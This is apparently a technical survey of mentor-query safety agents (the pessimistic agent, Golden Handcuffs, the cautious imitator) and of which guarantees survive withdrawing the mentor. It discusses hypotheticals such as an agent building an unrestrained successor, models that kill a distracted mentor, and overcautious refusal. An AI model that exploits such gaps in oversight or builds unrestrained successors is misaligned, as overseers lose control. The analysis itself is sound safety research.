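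1. The twin is on the agent's list. A program for it only has to run the true environment's program and check at each step whether E has happened, and the list contains every world-model within given limits on time and memory.
2. While E has not happened, the twin and the truth predict everything equally well. Bayes' rule changes both beliefs by the same factor, so their ratio stays at its starting value, c_E = w(μ_E) / w(μ).
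3. Belief in the truth is unlikely to fall far. The chance that it ever drops to 1/k of its starting value is at most 1/k.
4. The top set leaves out less than 1 − β of the agent's belief. Whenever belief in the twin exceeds 1 − β, the twin therefore belongs to the top set.
5. In that case, any policy that causes E now has a worst-case value of zero. If some other policy has a positive one, the agent prefers it. If none has, the agent queries.

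The argument can fail only if belief in the truth falls to (1 − β)/c_E or lower. By the third step, the chance of this is at most (1 − β)/(c_E × w(μ)), which is the term in the theorem.

*Bad Universal Priors and Notions of Optimality* (Leike and Hutter, 2015) had already presented the same device as a warning. It described an environment that behaves normally until the agent departs from some chosen policy, and then gives no reward ever again. Following the policy never produces evidence against this environment, so an agent that initially gives it enough probability will stick to the policy, even a poor one, as long as it expects more than a very small reward from doing so. Leike and Hutter called such a prior dogmatic and treated the result as a malfunction. In the pessimistic agent, the same reluctance is the safeguard, though it keeps the agent from safe unfamiliar actions as well as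 dangerous ones.

### Where avoidance survives

Cohen and Hutter do not consider withdrawal, but their proof is short enough to run again without the mentor.

The first two steps concern the list of world-models and the ratio of two beliefs, so they are unaffected. The third is the only step that involves chance, and it holds whoever chooses the actions. This is because the agent judges a world-model by how well it predicted observations and rewards given the actions, and the rule that produced the actions cancels out. Bengio, Cohen and colleagues (2024), in *Can a Bayesian Oracle Prevent Harm from an Agent?*, explain the bound with a share whose price is 1 divided by the belief in the truth. On average this price never rises, so it has at most a 1% chance of reaching 100 times its starting level. Otherwise, an investor could expect to profit by buying at the start and selling at that level.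 They also show that the bound is tight, so it can't be improved in general.

The fourth step is arithmetic. Only the fifth involves the mentor, and only when every policy has a worst-case value of zero. At all other timesteps, the agent's preferred policy has a positive worst-case value and so does not cause E. If the agent follows that policy when the random draw would have led to a query, it still avoids E, though it may get less reward.

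The theorem for the agent without a mentor therefore has the same probability bound but a different exception. With probability at least 1 − (1 − β)/(c_E × w(μ)), the agent never causes E for the first time, except perhaps at a compulsory step.

A related corollary survives without exception, because its proof does not involve the mentor. Cohen and Hutter show that, with the same probability, a policy that causes an unprecedented E has no worst-case value from that moment on, so causing E is never useful to the agent as a means to reward. After withdrawal, the agent still has no reason to cause E, though it also has no reason to avoid E at a compulsory step.

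### Compulsory steps after withdrawal

In the table with β = 0.96, the old road and the bridge both have a worst-case value of zero because of D. If the bridge is in fact too weak, this tie is harmless with a mentor who knows about the bridge, since the agent queries and the mentor keeps to the old road. Without a mentor, the agent may cross the bridge, because Cohen and Hutter's definition allows it to break ties in any way.

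Their appendix proves that compulsory queries occur only finitely often, with probability 1, and this still holds after the mentor is withdrawn. The proof uses two facts. The predictions of all top-set models about the agent's own behaviour converge on the truth, whatever policy the agent follows, and real rewards never fall below a positive minimum. Eventually, every top-set model must therefore predict some reward from the agent's next action, which is impossible at a compulsory step. Neither fact involves the mentor, so the result holds with any fallback as long as the agent keeps receiving these rewards.

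At each compulsory step, whatever action the agent takes, some model in the top set is certain that the action will earn nothing now. The agent then receives a positive reward, which permanently rules out that model. A list of N world-models therefore allows at most N − 1 compulsory steps. With an infinite list, the number of compulsory steps is finite but has no known upper limit, and the proof does not establish when the last one occurs.

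Some steps are compulsory because of their number alone, a consequence that Cohen and Hutter do not draw. "This is step n" is an event in their sense, and every action at step n causes it. The event's twin gives normal rewards until step n and none afterwards, as D does. If this twin is in the top set at step n, the step is compulsory. A β high enough to protect against a catastrophe with a given c_E therefore also forces a query at every step n for which the event "this is step n" has a c_E at least as high.

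To see how many steps this affects, suppose that each extra bit of description halves a world-model's prior, that the agent's belief in the true model is 0.5, and that 1 − β is about 5 in a billion. The top set then contains the twin of every event that takes up to 26 extra bits to describe. The Elias delta code, a standard binary code for whole numbers, needs at most 26 bits for any number below 262,144. Ignoring the few bits needed for the instruction to stop giving reward, the agent would have to query the mentor at every step before step 262,144, which takes about three days at one step a second. Probation has to last at least that long before the agent can act for itself. Cohen and Hutter likewise mention in their announcement that a more pessimistic agent needs more observations before it starts acting.

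After step 262,144, only step numbers with unusually short descriptions remain, but some of them are very large. For example, in a notation with sixteen symbols, 9^9^9 takes five symbols, or 20 bits, but has about 370 million digits.

Raising β therefore has a different effect once the mentor has gone. While the mentor is available, a higher β makes the agent safer but increases the number of queries. After withdrawal, it also turns protected steps into compulsory ones. Over any fixed period after withdrawal, a β close enough to 1 will almost certainly make every step compulsory, and the worst-case values then no longer distinguish a catastrophe from any other outcome. Designers can push the probability of failure towards zero by raising β only if they also supply a safe fallback.

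### A fallback in place of the mentor

If the fallback never causes E, it can take the mentor's place in the fifth step of the proof, and the original bound holds without exceptions. Unlike the mentor, the fallback doesn't need to be good at earning reward, and it only has to act at compulsory steps. But it must be safe wherever a compulsory step might occur. For example, pausing is a safe fallback for a delivery agent at the roadside, but not on a railway crossing.

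At a calendar step, a small reward for pausing refutes the twin, and the agent can carry on at the next step. If pausing earns nothing, the twin's prediction comes true, and the agent must pause at every later step too. Cohen and Hutter state in their announcement that letting rewards fall to zero would invalidate the performance results but not the safety results. That is true while a mentor answers, or if the fallback is safe. If the agent instead breaks ties at random, zero rewards can keep returning it to unprotected steps forever.

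Bengio and colleagues tested something close to a permanent stop. Their agent chose among ten options for up to 25 steps, and an option exploded if its reward passed a certain threshold. A guardrail rejected any option that was too dangerous under at least one sufficiently plausible theory of the rewards. If it rejected all ten, the episode ended. Over 10,000 episodes, the most cautious settings led to few explosions but also little reward, because the guardrail rejected almost everything. Bengio and colleagues list limiting this overcaution as an open problem and suggest using a mentor who demonstrates harmless behaviour, which would not help operators who are trying to do without one.

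Another possible repair is to ignore models like D, under which the agent's choice makes no difference, but this achieves little. Taking a particular action at step n, such as turning left, is also an event, and each such event has a twin that penalizes only that action. Together these twins again reduce every policy's value to zero. With eight actions, each twin takes only three more bits to describe than the calendar twin, so the repair helps only at steps whose numbers were already near the limit on description length.

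### Falling behind the mentor

The performance guarantee depends on the agent continuing to query the mentor. Cohen and Hutter argue by contradiction, assuming that the agent keeps falling short of the mentor by some fixed margin. At the steps where it does, the probability that the random draw triggers a query stays above some positive number, so the queries continue. The mentor's answers make the top-set models accurate about what happens when the mentor acts for one step, then for two, and so on. Since the agent could plan to do what the mentor does for the next k steps, any remaining shortfall must come from rewards more than k steps away. For large k, discounting makes these rewards too small to account for the margin.

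After withdrawal the agent can no longer query the mentor, so the argument stops at its second sentence and its conclusion can be false. Suppose that A in the table is true, so the bridge is sound, and that β = 0.9. Travelling on the old road eventually rules out B and D, but it cannot rule out C, which is A's twin for the event of crossing. The agent's belief settles at about 77% for A and 23% for C, so C remains in the top set. The agent therefore keeps to the old road and earns 0.5, where the mentor would earn 0.9.

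With the mentor present, the agent would query with a probability of about 15% at each step, and one crossing would refute C. Without the mentor, the agent never crosses, so the shortfall of 0.4 is permanent, as is the 15% chance that it would have queried. The result that θ_t tends to zero therefore fails too, since its proof uses the performance theorem. A query probability that stays above zero does not necessarily mean the agent is in danger, because none of these missed queries is compulsory.

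### What probation buys

Cohen and Hutter suggest improving their bound by letting the mentor lead for the first N steps, then taking the agent's beliefs as its new prior, which may make w(μ) quite large. We can likewise replace w(μ) with the probability the agent assigns to μ at withdrawal. The next table gives the largest 1 − β that keeps the chance of failure at 1%, again for a prior that halves with each extra bit.

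| Extra bits to describe the event | Belief in the truth 2^-100 | Belief 0.5 | Belief just under 1 |
|---|---|---|---|
| 10 | 7.7 × 10^-36 | 4.9 × 10^-6 | 9.8 × 10^-6 |
| 20 | 7.5 × 10^-39 | 4.8 × 10^-9 | 9.5 × 10^-9 |
| 40 | 7.2 × 10^-45 | 4.5 × 10^-15 | 9.1 × 10^-15 |

The middle row has c_E = 2^-20, or about one in a million. If the agent's belief in the truth is 0.5, the result is 0.01 × 2^-20 × 0.5, which is the 5 in a billion used above. An agent that starts with a belief of 2^-100 and reaches 0.5 during probation improves its bound by a factor of about 10^30. After that, even perfect knowledge of everything it has observed could only double the figure.

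Only c_E remains, and no record without the event can change it. After a million uneventful steps, or a billion, the truth is still about a million times as probable as its twin, as it was at the start. Counting incident-free steps, as statistical certification does, therefore does not change the ratio. Bengio and colleagues describe a similar pair of theories, one in which the data show whether harm has occurred and another in which they show whether someone has recorded harm. The odds between the two stay the same until the recording first fails.

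The designers also don't know the numbers they need. As with BoMAI's bound, they don't know the agent's belief in the truth, and they can only guess the number of bits for a disaster nobody has thought of. Ebtekar and Cohen criticise the bound for depending on the true environment's complexity, which their own agent's safety bound does not. Any system people could build would also have to approximate these beliefs. Suwandi (2026), in *Approximate Universal Prediction under Interaction*, gives an example in which an ideal planner and a learned one both decide not to call a mentor, yet in one of two possible worlds the ideal planner never fails and the learned one always does.

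Probation can also make the agent useful. The agent treats every simple unprecedented event as a possible catastrophe, including harmless ones its work will require, such as crossing a bridge. When the mentor causes one of these events and a normal reward follows, the agent rules out the model that predicted catastrophe. Other models predict catastrophe at the second crossing, or the hundredth, so one demonstration may not be enough. Operators who plan to withdraw the mentor should therefore have the mentor cross the bridge repeatedly during probation, and do anything else the agent will later need to do. The agent will probably never try anything the mentor leaves out, except at a compulsory step.

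## The Golden Handcuffs agent: exploration queries and safety queries

Ebtekar and Cohen's Golden Handcuffs agent, published in April 2026, has separate triggers for exploration queries and safety queries. Each kind also has its own total, so operators could end one kind of query and keep the other.

Real rewards lie between 0 and 1, but the agent believes that rewards as low as −L are possible, where L is a large number that the designers choose. After a long run of good rewards, it has a great deal to lose from any new scheme that might lead to −L. Its hypotheses include every environment that a program can simulate, with more weight on those that have shorter descriptions. From these it works out the highest value it can expect, meaning discounted reward on a scale from −L to 1. It normally takes the action with the highest expected value, but it hands control to a mentor in two cases:

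- **Exploration.** At step t, with probability t^(−1/3), it picks one of its mentors at random and lets that mentor act for ln t / (6(1 − γ)) steps, where γ is the discount factor.
- **Safety.** Whenever its highest expected value is −1 or lower, a mentor acts.

With a large L, a slight suspicion is enough for a safety deferral. Suppose the agent assigns probability p to receiving −L at every future step, and probability 1 − p to receiving 1 at every future step. The value is then 1 − (L + 1)p, which falls to −1 when p reaches 2/(L + 1). With L = 1,000, this is about 0.2%.

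### Exploration never ends

The expected number of exploratory steps among the first T is at most T^(2/3) × ln T / (4(1 − γ)). The table gives the figures for γ = 0.9, where the agent looks roughly ten steps ahead.

| Step T | Chance of starting to explore | Length of the stretch | Largest expected share of steps so far |
|---|---|---|---|
| one million | 1% | 23 steps | 35% |
| one billion | 0.1% | 35 steps | 5% |
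| one trillion | 0.01% | 46 steps | 0.7% |

This total number of queries is sublinear, but the agent never stops exploring, because its exploration probabilities t^(−1/3) have an infinite sum. If its mentors leave after step one billion, it will next try to explore about a thousand steps later.

The exponent −1/3 balances time spent exploring against prediction errors. If the agent explored with probability t^(−a) at step t, exploration would take up about T^(1−a) of the first T steps. A larger a reduces this time but gives the agent fewer chances to correct its predictions about what its mentors would achieve. In Ebtekar and Cohen's proof, the resulting errors add a term that grows like T^(2a). The two terms grow at the same rate when a = 1/3, apart from the logarithm.

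### Why the safety total is finite

The expected number of safety deferrals over the agent's whole life is at most

L / (1 − γ) × ln(1/w_μ)

where w_μ is the prior weight of the true environment. The bound comes from counting false alarms:

1. For its value to fall to −1, the agent must give negative rewards a probability of at least 1/L, averaged over future steps with nearer steps counting for more.
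2. Negative rewards never arrive, so every such prediction counts against the agent's forecasts. Over its whole life, the probabilities it gives to a negative reward at the next step add up to at most ln(1/w_μ) on average.
3. For predictions s steps ahead, the limit is s times as high. With the discount as weights, the average distance ahead is 1/(1 − γ) steps.

With γ = 0.9, L = 1,000 and a prior weight of 2^-100, the three factors are 1,000, 10 and 69.3, so the agent makes at most about 690,000 safety deferrals. At one step a second, an agent could defer at every step for its first eight days and stay within this bound.

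### Stopping complexity

The safety theorem identifies some of the moments when the agent must defer. It uses a measure of novelty that Ebtekar and Cohen call stopping complexity, which Vovk and Pavlovic (2016) introduced as "time complexity" in *Universal probability-free prediction*. The stopping complexity of a history is the length in bits of the shortest program that reads the history from the beginning and halts at its end without reading further.

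*Plain stopping time and conditional complexities revisited* (Andreev, Posobin and Shen, 2017) explains the idea with directions to a driver. "Take the Nth exit" needs more bits as N grows, whereas "the first exit after the first bridge" is short however far away the bridge is. The directions cannot be "the last exit before the bridge", because a driver at that exit has not yet seen the bridge.

Similarly, a delivery agent's first bridge crossing has a short description, whether it happens on the first day or after ten uneventful years. Most later crossings need a longer description, because it must also specify which crossing it is. In any one history, fewer than 2^n moments have a complexity below n, so Vovk and Pavlovic use low complexity as a sign that something rare has just happened.

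The theorem uses the stopping probability, which is the chance that a program made of random bits halts exactly at the current moment. A program of k bits contributes 2^-k to this chance, so a moment with a short description has a high stopping probability. Ebtekar and Cohen prove that, for some constant C, a mentor takes over whenever the stopping probability is at least C/(L + 1). When the agent acts for itself, its action never leads to a moment that reaches this threshold.

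The proof resembles the one with twin environments. Any world that fits the history so far can be combined with any program that halts at the present moment to describe a world that behaves normally until the program halts and then gives −L forever. No past observation counts against such worlds, so together they keep a share of the agent's belief at least proportional to the stopping probability. Once that share reaches 2/(L + 1), the agent's value is −1 or lower.

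This argument doesn't refer to the true environment, so the theorem holds with certainty at every step. Cohen and Hutter's precedent theorem instead holds with a probability that depends on the agent's prior belief in the true environment. For the Golden Handcuffs agent, the true environment's weight affects only the bounds on safety deferrals and performance.

### The price of a large L

Suppose a program of K bits can decide whether an event, such as a particular accident, has just happened. If L is at least 2^(K + C), where C is another constant, the agent never causes the event before a mentor does. Each extra bit in the event's description halves the weight of the worlds in which the event leads to −L, so L has to double to compensate.

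The bound on safety deferrals is proportional to L, so it doubles as well. The following figures again use γ = 0.9 and a prior weight of 2^-100.

| K + C | Smallest L | Safety deferrals, at most | Time at one step a second |
|---|---|---|---|
| 10 bits | 1,024 | 710,000 | 8 days |
| 20 bits | 1.05 million | 727 million | 23 years |
| 40 bits | 1.1 trillion | 7.6 × 10^14 | 24 million years |

Forty bits can store only five characters of ordinary text, and the constant uses some of those bits. A description of a real accident would be far longer.

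These totals are upper limits, but the true number of deferrals must also be large, because step numbers alone force deferrals, as they do for the pessimistic agent. Vovk and Pavlovic show that a moment is at most a constant more complex than its step number. Ignoring constants, an agent protected against all events of up to 40 bits must therefore defer at every step whose number takes up to 40 bits to encode. With the Elias delta code, this includes every step before about 2.1 billion, or 68 years at one step a second. Operators who can provide only a short probation have to choose a small L, which protects only against very simple events.

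A larger L gives some protection against repetition. The agent can cause an event for the nth time only if n × (log₂(n + 1))² is greater than L / 2^(K + C). If L is a thousand times the minimum, the event must have happened 36 times before the agent can cause it. This also applies to harmless events, so mentors may have to demonstrate a useful new action dozens of times during probation.

### Ending exploration

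Suppose the mentors stop exploring after step T but still answer safety queries. Ebtekar and Cohen do not discuss withdrawal, but their proofs let us work out what changes.

The safety theorem still holds, because it depends only on the agent's prior and on the rule that a mentor takes over when the value is too low. The optimizing policy does not change, since it already plans as if no mentor will take over. The bound on safety deferrals stays the same, because its proof covers any policy under which real rewards are never negative.

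The proof that the agent comes to match its best mentor fails when the chance of exploration is zero. It relies on the chance that, at any step where the agent is in charge, a mentor might take over for a long stretch. If the agent's predictions about that mentor were badly wrong, its predictions about its own future would also be wrong, by an amount that depends on the chance of a takeover. The total error in the predictions about its own future is finite, so the errors about the mentor can grow only slowly. Without exploration, predictions about the mentor no longer affect predictions about the agent's own future, and nothing limits how wrong they can be.

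Suppose a ferry opens after exploration has ended and is better than any road. A mentor would take it, but with a large enough L the agent will never board, because boarding a ferry for the first time is a simple event that has never happened. If exploration had continued, a mentor would eventually have taken the ferry often enough for the agent to use it. With exploration over, that can happen only if a mentor boards during a safety deferral.

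The performance theorem still covers the steps before exploration ended, but it is of little use at any realistic date. It limits the expected sum of the squared shortfalls against the best mentor. Each shortfall is at most 1, so the sum over T steps is at most T for any agent. With a single mentor, γ = 0.9, L = 1,000 and a prior weight of 2^-100, the theorem's limit stays above T until about step 2 × 10^25, which would take some 700 million years at a billion steps a second. The agent may match its mentor much sooner, but operators would have to measure its results to find out.

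Ending only exploration could still save most of the mentors' time. With L = 1,000, exploration may take up to 52 million of the first billion steps, while the expected number of safety deferrals over the agent's whole life is at most about 690,000. But the mentors would have to remain on call and respond before the agent's next action.

### Ending the answers to safety queries

Safety queries often come immediately after something new happens. Suppose a bridge collapses in front of the delivery agent for the first time. The collapse has a short description, so with a large enough L the agent hands control to the mentor at once. Ebtekar and Cohen note that the mentor can then take any precaution, including shutting the agent down.

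If nobody answers and the agent acts on its best guess, the safety theorem does not apply to that action. The proof relies on the agent acting only when its value is above −1, which rules out any action that would bring the value down to −1. When the value is already that low, even the best action has a value of −1 or lower. The agent then chooses the option it considers least bad, which may cause a second unprecedented event.

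As with the pessimistic agent, the guarantee survives in full if a fallback that never causes the event replaces the mentor. Ebtekar and Cohen allow mentors to be programs, so operators could dismiss the human mentors and keep a simple program that brings the vehicle to a safe stop. They also show that if all the mentors are short programs and L is large enough, the agent never takes an action that every mentor would rule out. The program must still be safe in situations nobody has seen before, which is hard to test.

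Pausing for no reward can trap the pessimistic agent, but the Golden Handcuffs agent's feared outcome is a reward of −L, so a reward of 0 is evidence against it. The bound on safety deferrals holds for any policy, so if the agent pauses at every unanswered safety query, the average number of paused steps is finite and has the same limit as before. At one step a second, the pauses might add up to eight days with L = 1,000, but the limit is 24 million years with L = 1.1 trillion.

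### No safe date

Safety queries may continue after a long probation even though their total is finite, so operators may still need a fallback. They can try to estimate how many queries are left by treating the agent's beliefs at the end of probation as a new prior. If the agent then gives the true environment a probability of 0.5, the expected number of further safety queries is at most about 6,900, for L = 1,000 and γ = 0.9. To lower this limit to 0.01, the probability would have to reach 0.999999.

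More uneventful experience may never raise the agent's belief in the truth to the required level, because it does not change the odds between the truth and its twins. A twin whose description is 19 bits longer than the truth's keeps about two millionths as much belief as the truth, which is enough to hold the agent below that level. As with BoMAI's bound, the operators also cannot tell how strongly the agent believes the truth.

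Even deferrals caused by the step number alone have no predictable end. The last one comes no earlier than the largest step number with a sufficiently short description. Andreev (2017), in *Busy beavers and Kolmogorov complexity*, explains that the largest number with a description of at most n bits grows faster than any computable function of n. So if operators use a formula to set the withdrawal date from L, the date will come before the last forced deferral for every large enough L. An unprecedented event, such as a sensor's first failure, can also happen on any date.

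### Approximations and other limits

No computer can run the agent exactly, since even whether its value has fallen to −1 is undecidable. Ebtekar and Cohen suggest that neural networks might approximate it. Suwandi analysed the approximation error in a simplified version with a finite horizon. If the learned model's probabilities differ from the ideal ones by at most b, the values can differ by up to (L + 1)b. The approximate and ideal agents may therefore make different choices about whether to defer when the ideal value is within (L + 1)b of the threshold.

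Suwandi proposes raising the threshold by (L + 1)b, so that the approximate agent never skips a deferral that the ideal agent would make. With L = 1,000 and b = 0.1%, the threshold rises from −1 to about 0. With b = 0.2%, it rises above 1, the highest possible value, so the agent always defers. If L is 1.1 trillion, the agent can act for itself only if b is below about two parts in a trillion.

Accuracy is also hardest to guarantee in rare or new situations, where the agent most needs it. In Suwandi's analysis, the error bound for a history that occurs in only one training run in a million can be a thousand times looser than the overall bound, and there is no bound for a history that never occurs in training. A learned agent may therefore fail to recognise that it should defer in the new situations the safety query is meant for. A fallback would not help then, because the agent would not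 call it.

Ebtekar and Cohen acknowledge that their design treats good and bad novelty alike. It may prevent the agent from achieving results that require more skill than any mentor has. They suggest using more capable or more adventurous mentors, if someone can verify that these are safe. Safe mentors may be hard to find anyway, because a mentor who takes over has to deal with whatever the agent and the other mentors have already done.

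The agent might also build a successor without the same restraint, which a mentor might be unable to stop by taking over the original agent. The safety theorem can rule this out only if building such a successor is a simple enough event for the chosen L and has not already happened too many times. A mentor who routinely starts other programs during probation may set enough precedents for the agent to take the first step toward building one.

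## The cautious imitator and the probability it leaves for queries

The pessimistic agent and the Golden Handcuffs agent pursue rewards, and each needs a separate rule for when to query its mentor. The imitator of Cohen, Hutter and Nanda, first presented in 2021, has no rewards and only tries to choose actions as its mentor would. The way it chooses actions also determines how likely it is to query. It deliberately gives each action too little probability and queries with whatever probability is left.

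### The lowest credible probability

Cohen and colleagues' imitator has a finite or infinite list of mentor-models. Each model gives a probability for every action after any history.

1. It ranks the models by its current belief in them. It keeps a model if the belief in it is at least a fraction α of the combined belief in that model and all those ranked above it. The models it keeps form the top set.
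2. For each action, it finds the lowest probability that any model in the top set gives, and it takes the action with that probability.
3. With the probability left over, θ_t, it queries, and the mentor chooses.
4. If the mentor chose, it updates its beliefs. Its own actions are no evidence about the mentor, so after those it leaves its beliefs as they were.

Suppose a delivery agent reaches a junction with three mentor-models in mind.

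| Mentor-model | Belief | Left | Straight on | Right |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| A | 60% | 0.5 | 0.5 | 0 |
| B | 30% | 0.4 | 0.5 | 0.1 |
| C | 10% | 0.7 | 0.2 | 0.1 |

With α = 0.2, the imitator keeps A and B. The lowest probabilities they assign to the three actions are 0.4, 0.5 and 0, which add up to 0.9, so the imitator queries 10% of the time. With α = 0.05 it also keeps C, which lowers the probability of going straight on from 0.5 to 0.2, and it queries 40% of the time. In both cases it never turns right on its own, because A assigns that action a probability of 0.

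If the true model is in the top set, the imitator's own probability of taking an action is never higher than the mentor's. Nearly all the guarantees that survive the mentor's withdrawal depend on this inequality.

### What the theorems promise

Let w be the prior probability of the mentor's true policy; w must be above zero. The chance that the true model ever leaves the top set is at most α/w, so designers have to set α well below w without knowing w.

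In the comments on *Formal Solution to the Inner Alignment Problem* (michaelcohen, 2021), the first author's online announcement of the work, Koen Holtman described what can happen if the top set doesn't include the true model. Suppose there are ten billion models, equally probable at first. Every model but the true one copies the mentor perfectly until the mentor is distracted, and then kills the mentor. With α = 10^-4, the top set holds only 10,000 models, and the true one is almost certainly not among them. When the mentor is distracted, all 10,000 agree, so the imitator doesn't query. With α = 10^-11, the top set includes all ten billion models, and the true one's disagreement forces a query in time.

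The bound on queries concerns the cubes of the query probabilities:

expected sum of θ³ ≤ (number of actions) × (24/w + 12) / α³

The cube of θ in the bound comes from how the imitator learns. On steps where the mentor acts, the squared disagreements among the top models have a finite expected total. The query probability θ measures this disagreement, so squaring it gives two factors of θ. The third arises because the mentor acts only with probability θ. Cohen and colleagues say that the bound "allows infinite querying".

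The bound also grows at least as the fourth power of 1/w, because α has to be smaller than w. Some dependence on w is unavoidable. In the discussion of *Formal Solution to the Inner Alignment Problem*, the alignment researcher Paul Christiano imagined N equally credible models and N decisions, with at least one wrong model disagreeing with the true one at every decision. The imitator can't tell beforehand which decision is dangerous, so it has to query at all of them, and the number of queries grows as 1/w. Cohen agreed and added that the paper's bound is worse than that, but thought such a case far-fetched because in practice a single answer would often rule out at least half of the wrong models.

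The last theorem is about bad events. Let p be the chance that some event happens within t steps when the mentor is always in charge. Let q be the chance that it happens under the imitator while the true model is in the top set. At each step, the imitator's own choices give an action at most the mentor's probability, and queries add at most θ times as much again. The total is therefore at most 1 + θ times the mentor's probability, and these factors multiply from step to step. The proof also has to allow for events that tend to occur in runs with unusually many queries. It arrives at

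q ≤ p × exp((t² × S / q)^(1/3))

where S is the right-hand side of the query bound. Cohen and colleagues solve this for q and conclude that q goes to zero as p does, though much more slowly.

The theorem is of almost no practical use for events that are merely rare. With two actions, a prior of 1/2 on the true model, α = 0.01 and 1,000 steps, the formula limits q to something below 1 only if p is below about 10^-21,000. The theorem is useful for events that the mentor would never cause, because q is zero if p is zero.

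### Three fussy clients

Cohen and colleagues tested the imitator on an invented travel agency. The mentor recommends restaurants to three clients by answering four yes-or-no questions, such as whether the restaurant should have plenty of vegetarian options or a Michelin star. Each client wants each feature with probability 1/3, 2/3 or 1. With three clients and four features, there are 3^12, or 531,441, possible mentor-models. The imitator has 17 actions: it can give any of the 16 combinations of answers, or do nothing. A client quits when the recommendations received so far favour some other set of probabilities by more than 100 to 1.

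With α = 10^-14, the imitator queried the mentor 486.75 ± 52.63 times in 32,768 steps, averaged over 20 random seeds, and no client ever quit. The first client asks for a recommendation on a quarter of the steps and the other two on a sixteenth each, so the mentor handled about 4% of the requests.

The theorem allows far more. If all the models start with equal probability, it bounds the sum of the cubed query probabilities at about 2 × 10^50 for these settings. That sum can never exceed the number of steps, so the bound does not constrain a run of 32,768 steps. The limit on the probability of losing the true model is much more useful, at about five in a billion.

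The queries in this example also eventually stop, which Cohen and colleagues do not discuss. While a wrong model remains in the top set, some client's requests will provoke queries, and the answers count against that model. Once only the true model is left, the lowest probability for each action is the true one. These probabilities add up to 1, so θ is exactly zero. The imitator then receives no more answers, so its beliefs never change again. Operators could check for this by computing θ for each of the three clients, much as they could run the graduation test on Kosoy's agent. If θ is zero for all three, they could withdraw the mentor without loss.

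The date matters a great deal, though. Cohen and colleagues report the imitator's beliefs at step 1,000 of one run, which are enough to calculate its query probabilities at that step.

| Client | Chance that a request leads to a query at step 1,000 |
|---|---|
| 1 | 44% |
| 2 | 63% |
| 3 | 86% |

The imitator is already nearly certain about client 2, giving the best rival model only about 1/260,000 as much belief as the true one. But with α = 10^-14, rivals stay in the top set until they are far less credible than that. An average run needed 162 answers per client. Clients 2 and 3 each ask once every 16 steps, so collecting 162 answers for each takes about 2,600 steps even if the mentor answers every request.

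### Frozen beliefs

The imitator updates only on the mentor's choices, so it stops learning when the mentor leaves. Its beliefs and its top set stay as they were at the last answered query. The pessimistic agent and the Golden Handcuffs agent go on learning from observations and rewards.

If the true model is in the top set when the mentor is withdrawn, it stays there, because no later evidence can remove it. The α/w bound on the probability that the true model drops out of the top set therefore still holds unchanged.

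The query bound, which limits the sum of the cubes of the query probability θ, does not survive the mentor's withdrawal. During probation, θ falls because the mentor's answers remove models from the top set. After withdrawal there are no answers, so if θ was 5% at a junction, it is still 5% on the thousandth visit. If θ stays at any fixed level above zero, the sum of its cubes is infinite. The imitator also stops getting closer to the mentor's policy, so the theorem that it converges to that policy fails too.

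All this assumes that the operators don't record silence as an answer. Holtman continued the story of the murdered mentor to show what happens if they do. The imitator keeps querying the dead mentor, and each query returns the action of doing nothing. From this evidence it eventually infers that doing nothing was the mentor's policy all along, and it does nothing itself. The same would happen if the mentor had merely gone home. This gradual shutdown may be acceptable, but operators who want the imitator to keep working should leave unanswered queries out of its record.

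### Stopping instead of asking

Cohen and colleagues don't say what the imitator should do when nobody answers its queries. The bounds below for two fallbacks are derived here from the fallbacks' definitions. Both bounds assume that the true model is in the top set at withdrawal, and that the world responds to an action in the same way regardless of who chose it.

Under the first fallback, the agent stops for good the first time it would have queried. Take any history after withdrawal in which it hasn't yet stopped. The probability of that history is a product of the agent's probabilities for its actions and the world's probabilities for its responses. Each of the agent's factors is at most the mentor's, and the world's factors are the same in both cases. Adding up all the histories that contain a bad event gives

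chance of the bad event before the stop ≤ chance of it if the mentor had taken over at withdrawal

The bound has no extra factor, however long the agent runs and however high θ rises. Until the agent stops, this bound is better than the one for an imitator whose queries are answered, which allows a factor of 1 + θ at each step. The bound also needs an added α/w to cover the chance that the true model was already missing.

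Without the mentor, the agent may not run for long. If the travel agency's mentor had left at step 1,000 of the run described above, the imitator would have had a 20% chance of stopping at each step and lasted about five steps on average. With θ constant at 0.001, it would last about 1,000 steps.

The bound also doesn't cover what happens after the agent stops, including the consequences of stopping, so stopping has to be safe wherever the agent might do it. The same is true of the pessimistic agent's fallback. *Learning When Not to Learn* (Plaut, 2025) studies agents that risk irreparable harm and have no mentor, only the option to abstain. It recommends inaction when the evidence is insufficient.

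*Learning When to Stop* (2026) develops a similar fallback for an imitator that learns from a fixed record. The imitator may stop in the middle of a task when its training data contain too little information about its new surroundings. It should seldom stop in an environment like the one it trained in, and it should make few costly errors in a different one before it stops. These guarantees weaken gradually, instead of failing outright, when no policy on the imitator's list matches the mentor exactly. Cohen and colleagues have no such result for their imitator, and say that in many contexts it is unrealistic to expect the mentor's policy to be on the list.

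The cautious imitator can also restrain a reward-seeking agent after the mentor has gone. In *RL, but don't do anything I wouldn't do*, Cohen, Bengio and colleagues (2024) set a fixed limit on how far the agent's policy can depart from the imitator's. They measure the departure by KL divergence, which is infinite if the agent might do something the imitator never would. The imitator's probabilities are never higher than the mentor's, so any policy within the limit relative to the imitator is also within the same limit relative to the mentor. The proof uses only that inequality, so it doesn't require the mentor to remain available.

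The imitator can be so cautious that it gives every action a probability of zero, and the agent must then refuse to act. Cohen and colleagues would rather have it ask for help at such times, but they concede that this continuing need for human oversight "may be a significant drawback". They also know of no practical way to approximate the imitator. A group of separately trained models might approximate the top set, but they hesitate to recommend this where a catastrophe is possible, because the group might leave out a credible model.

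### Rescaling and carrying on

The second fallback keeps the agent working. When the agent's probabilities add up to only 1 − θ, it divides each by 1 − θ so that they add up to 1. Redrawing whenever the result is "query" has the same effect.

The agent's probability for an action is now at most 1/(1 − θ) times the mentor's. These factors multiply over a history, so the agent's probability of causing a bad event is at most the mentor's probability times the largest product that any history can reach. The table shows this product for a constant θ of 0.001, and the probability that an agent using the first fallback would still be running.

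| Steps after withdrawal | Chance that a stopping agent is still running | Limit on how much likelier a bad event becomes if the agent rescales |
|---|---|---|
| 100 | 90% | 1.1 times |
| 1,000 | 37% | 2.7 times |
| 10,000 | 0.0045% | 22,000 times |

Each figure in the last column is 1 divided by the figure beside it. A rescaling agent behaves like a stopping agent that happens not to have had to stop yet, and the bound weakens as that outcome becomes less likely.

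If the mentor has a one-in-a-million chance of causing some accident within 10,000 steps, the rescaling agent's chance is at most about 2%. If the mentor's chance is one in a thousand, the bound exceeds 1 and is useless. An event the mentor would never cause remains impossible for the agent, as long as θ never reaches 1.

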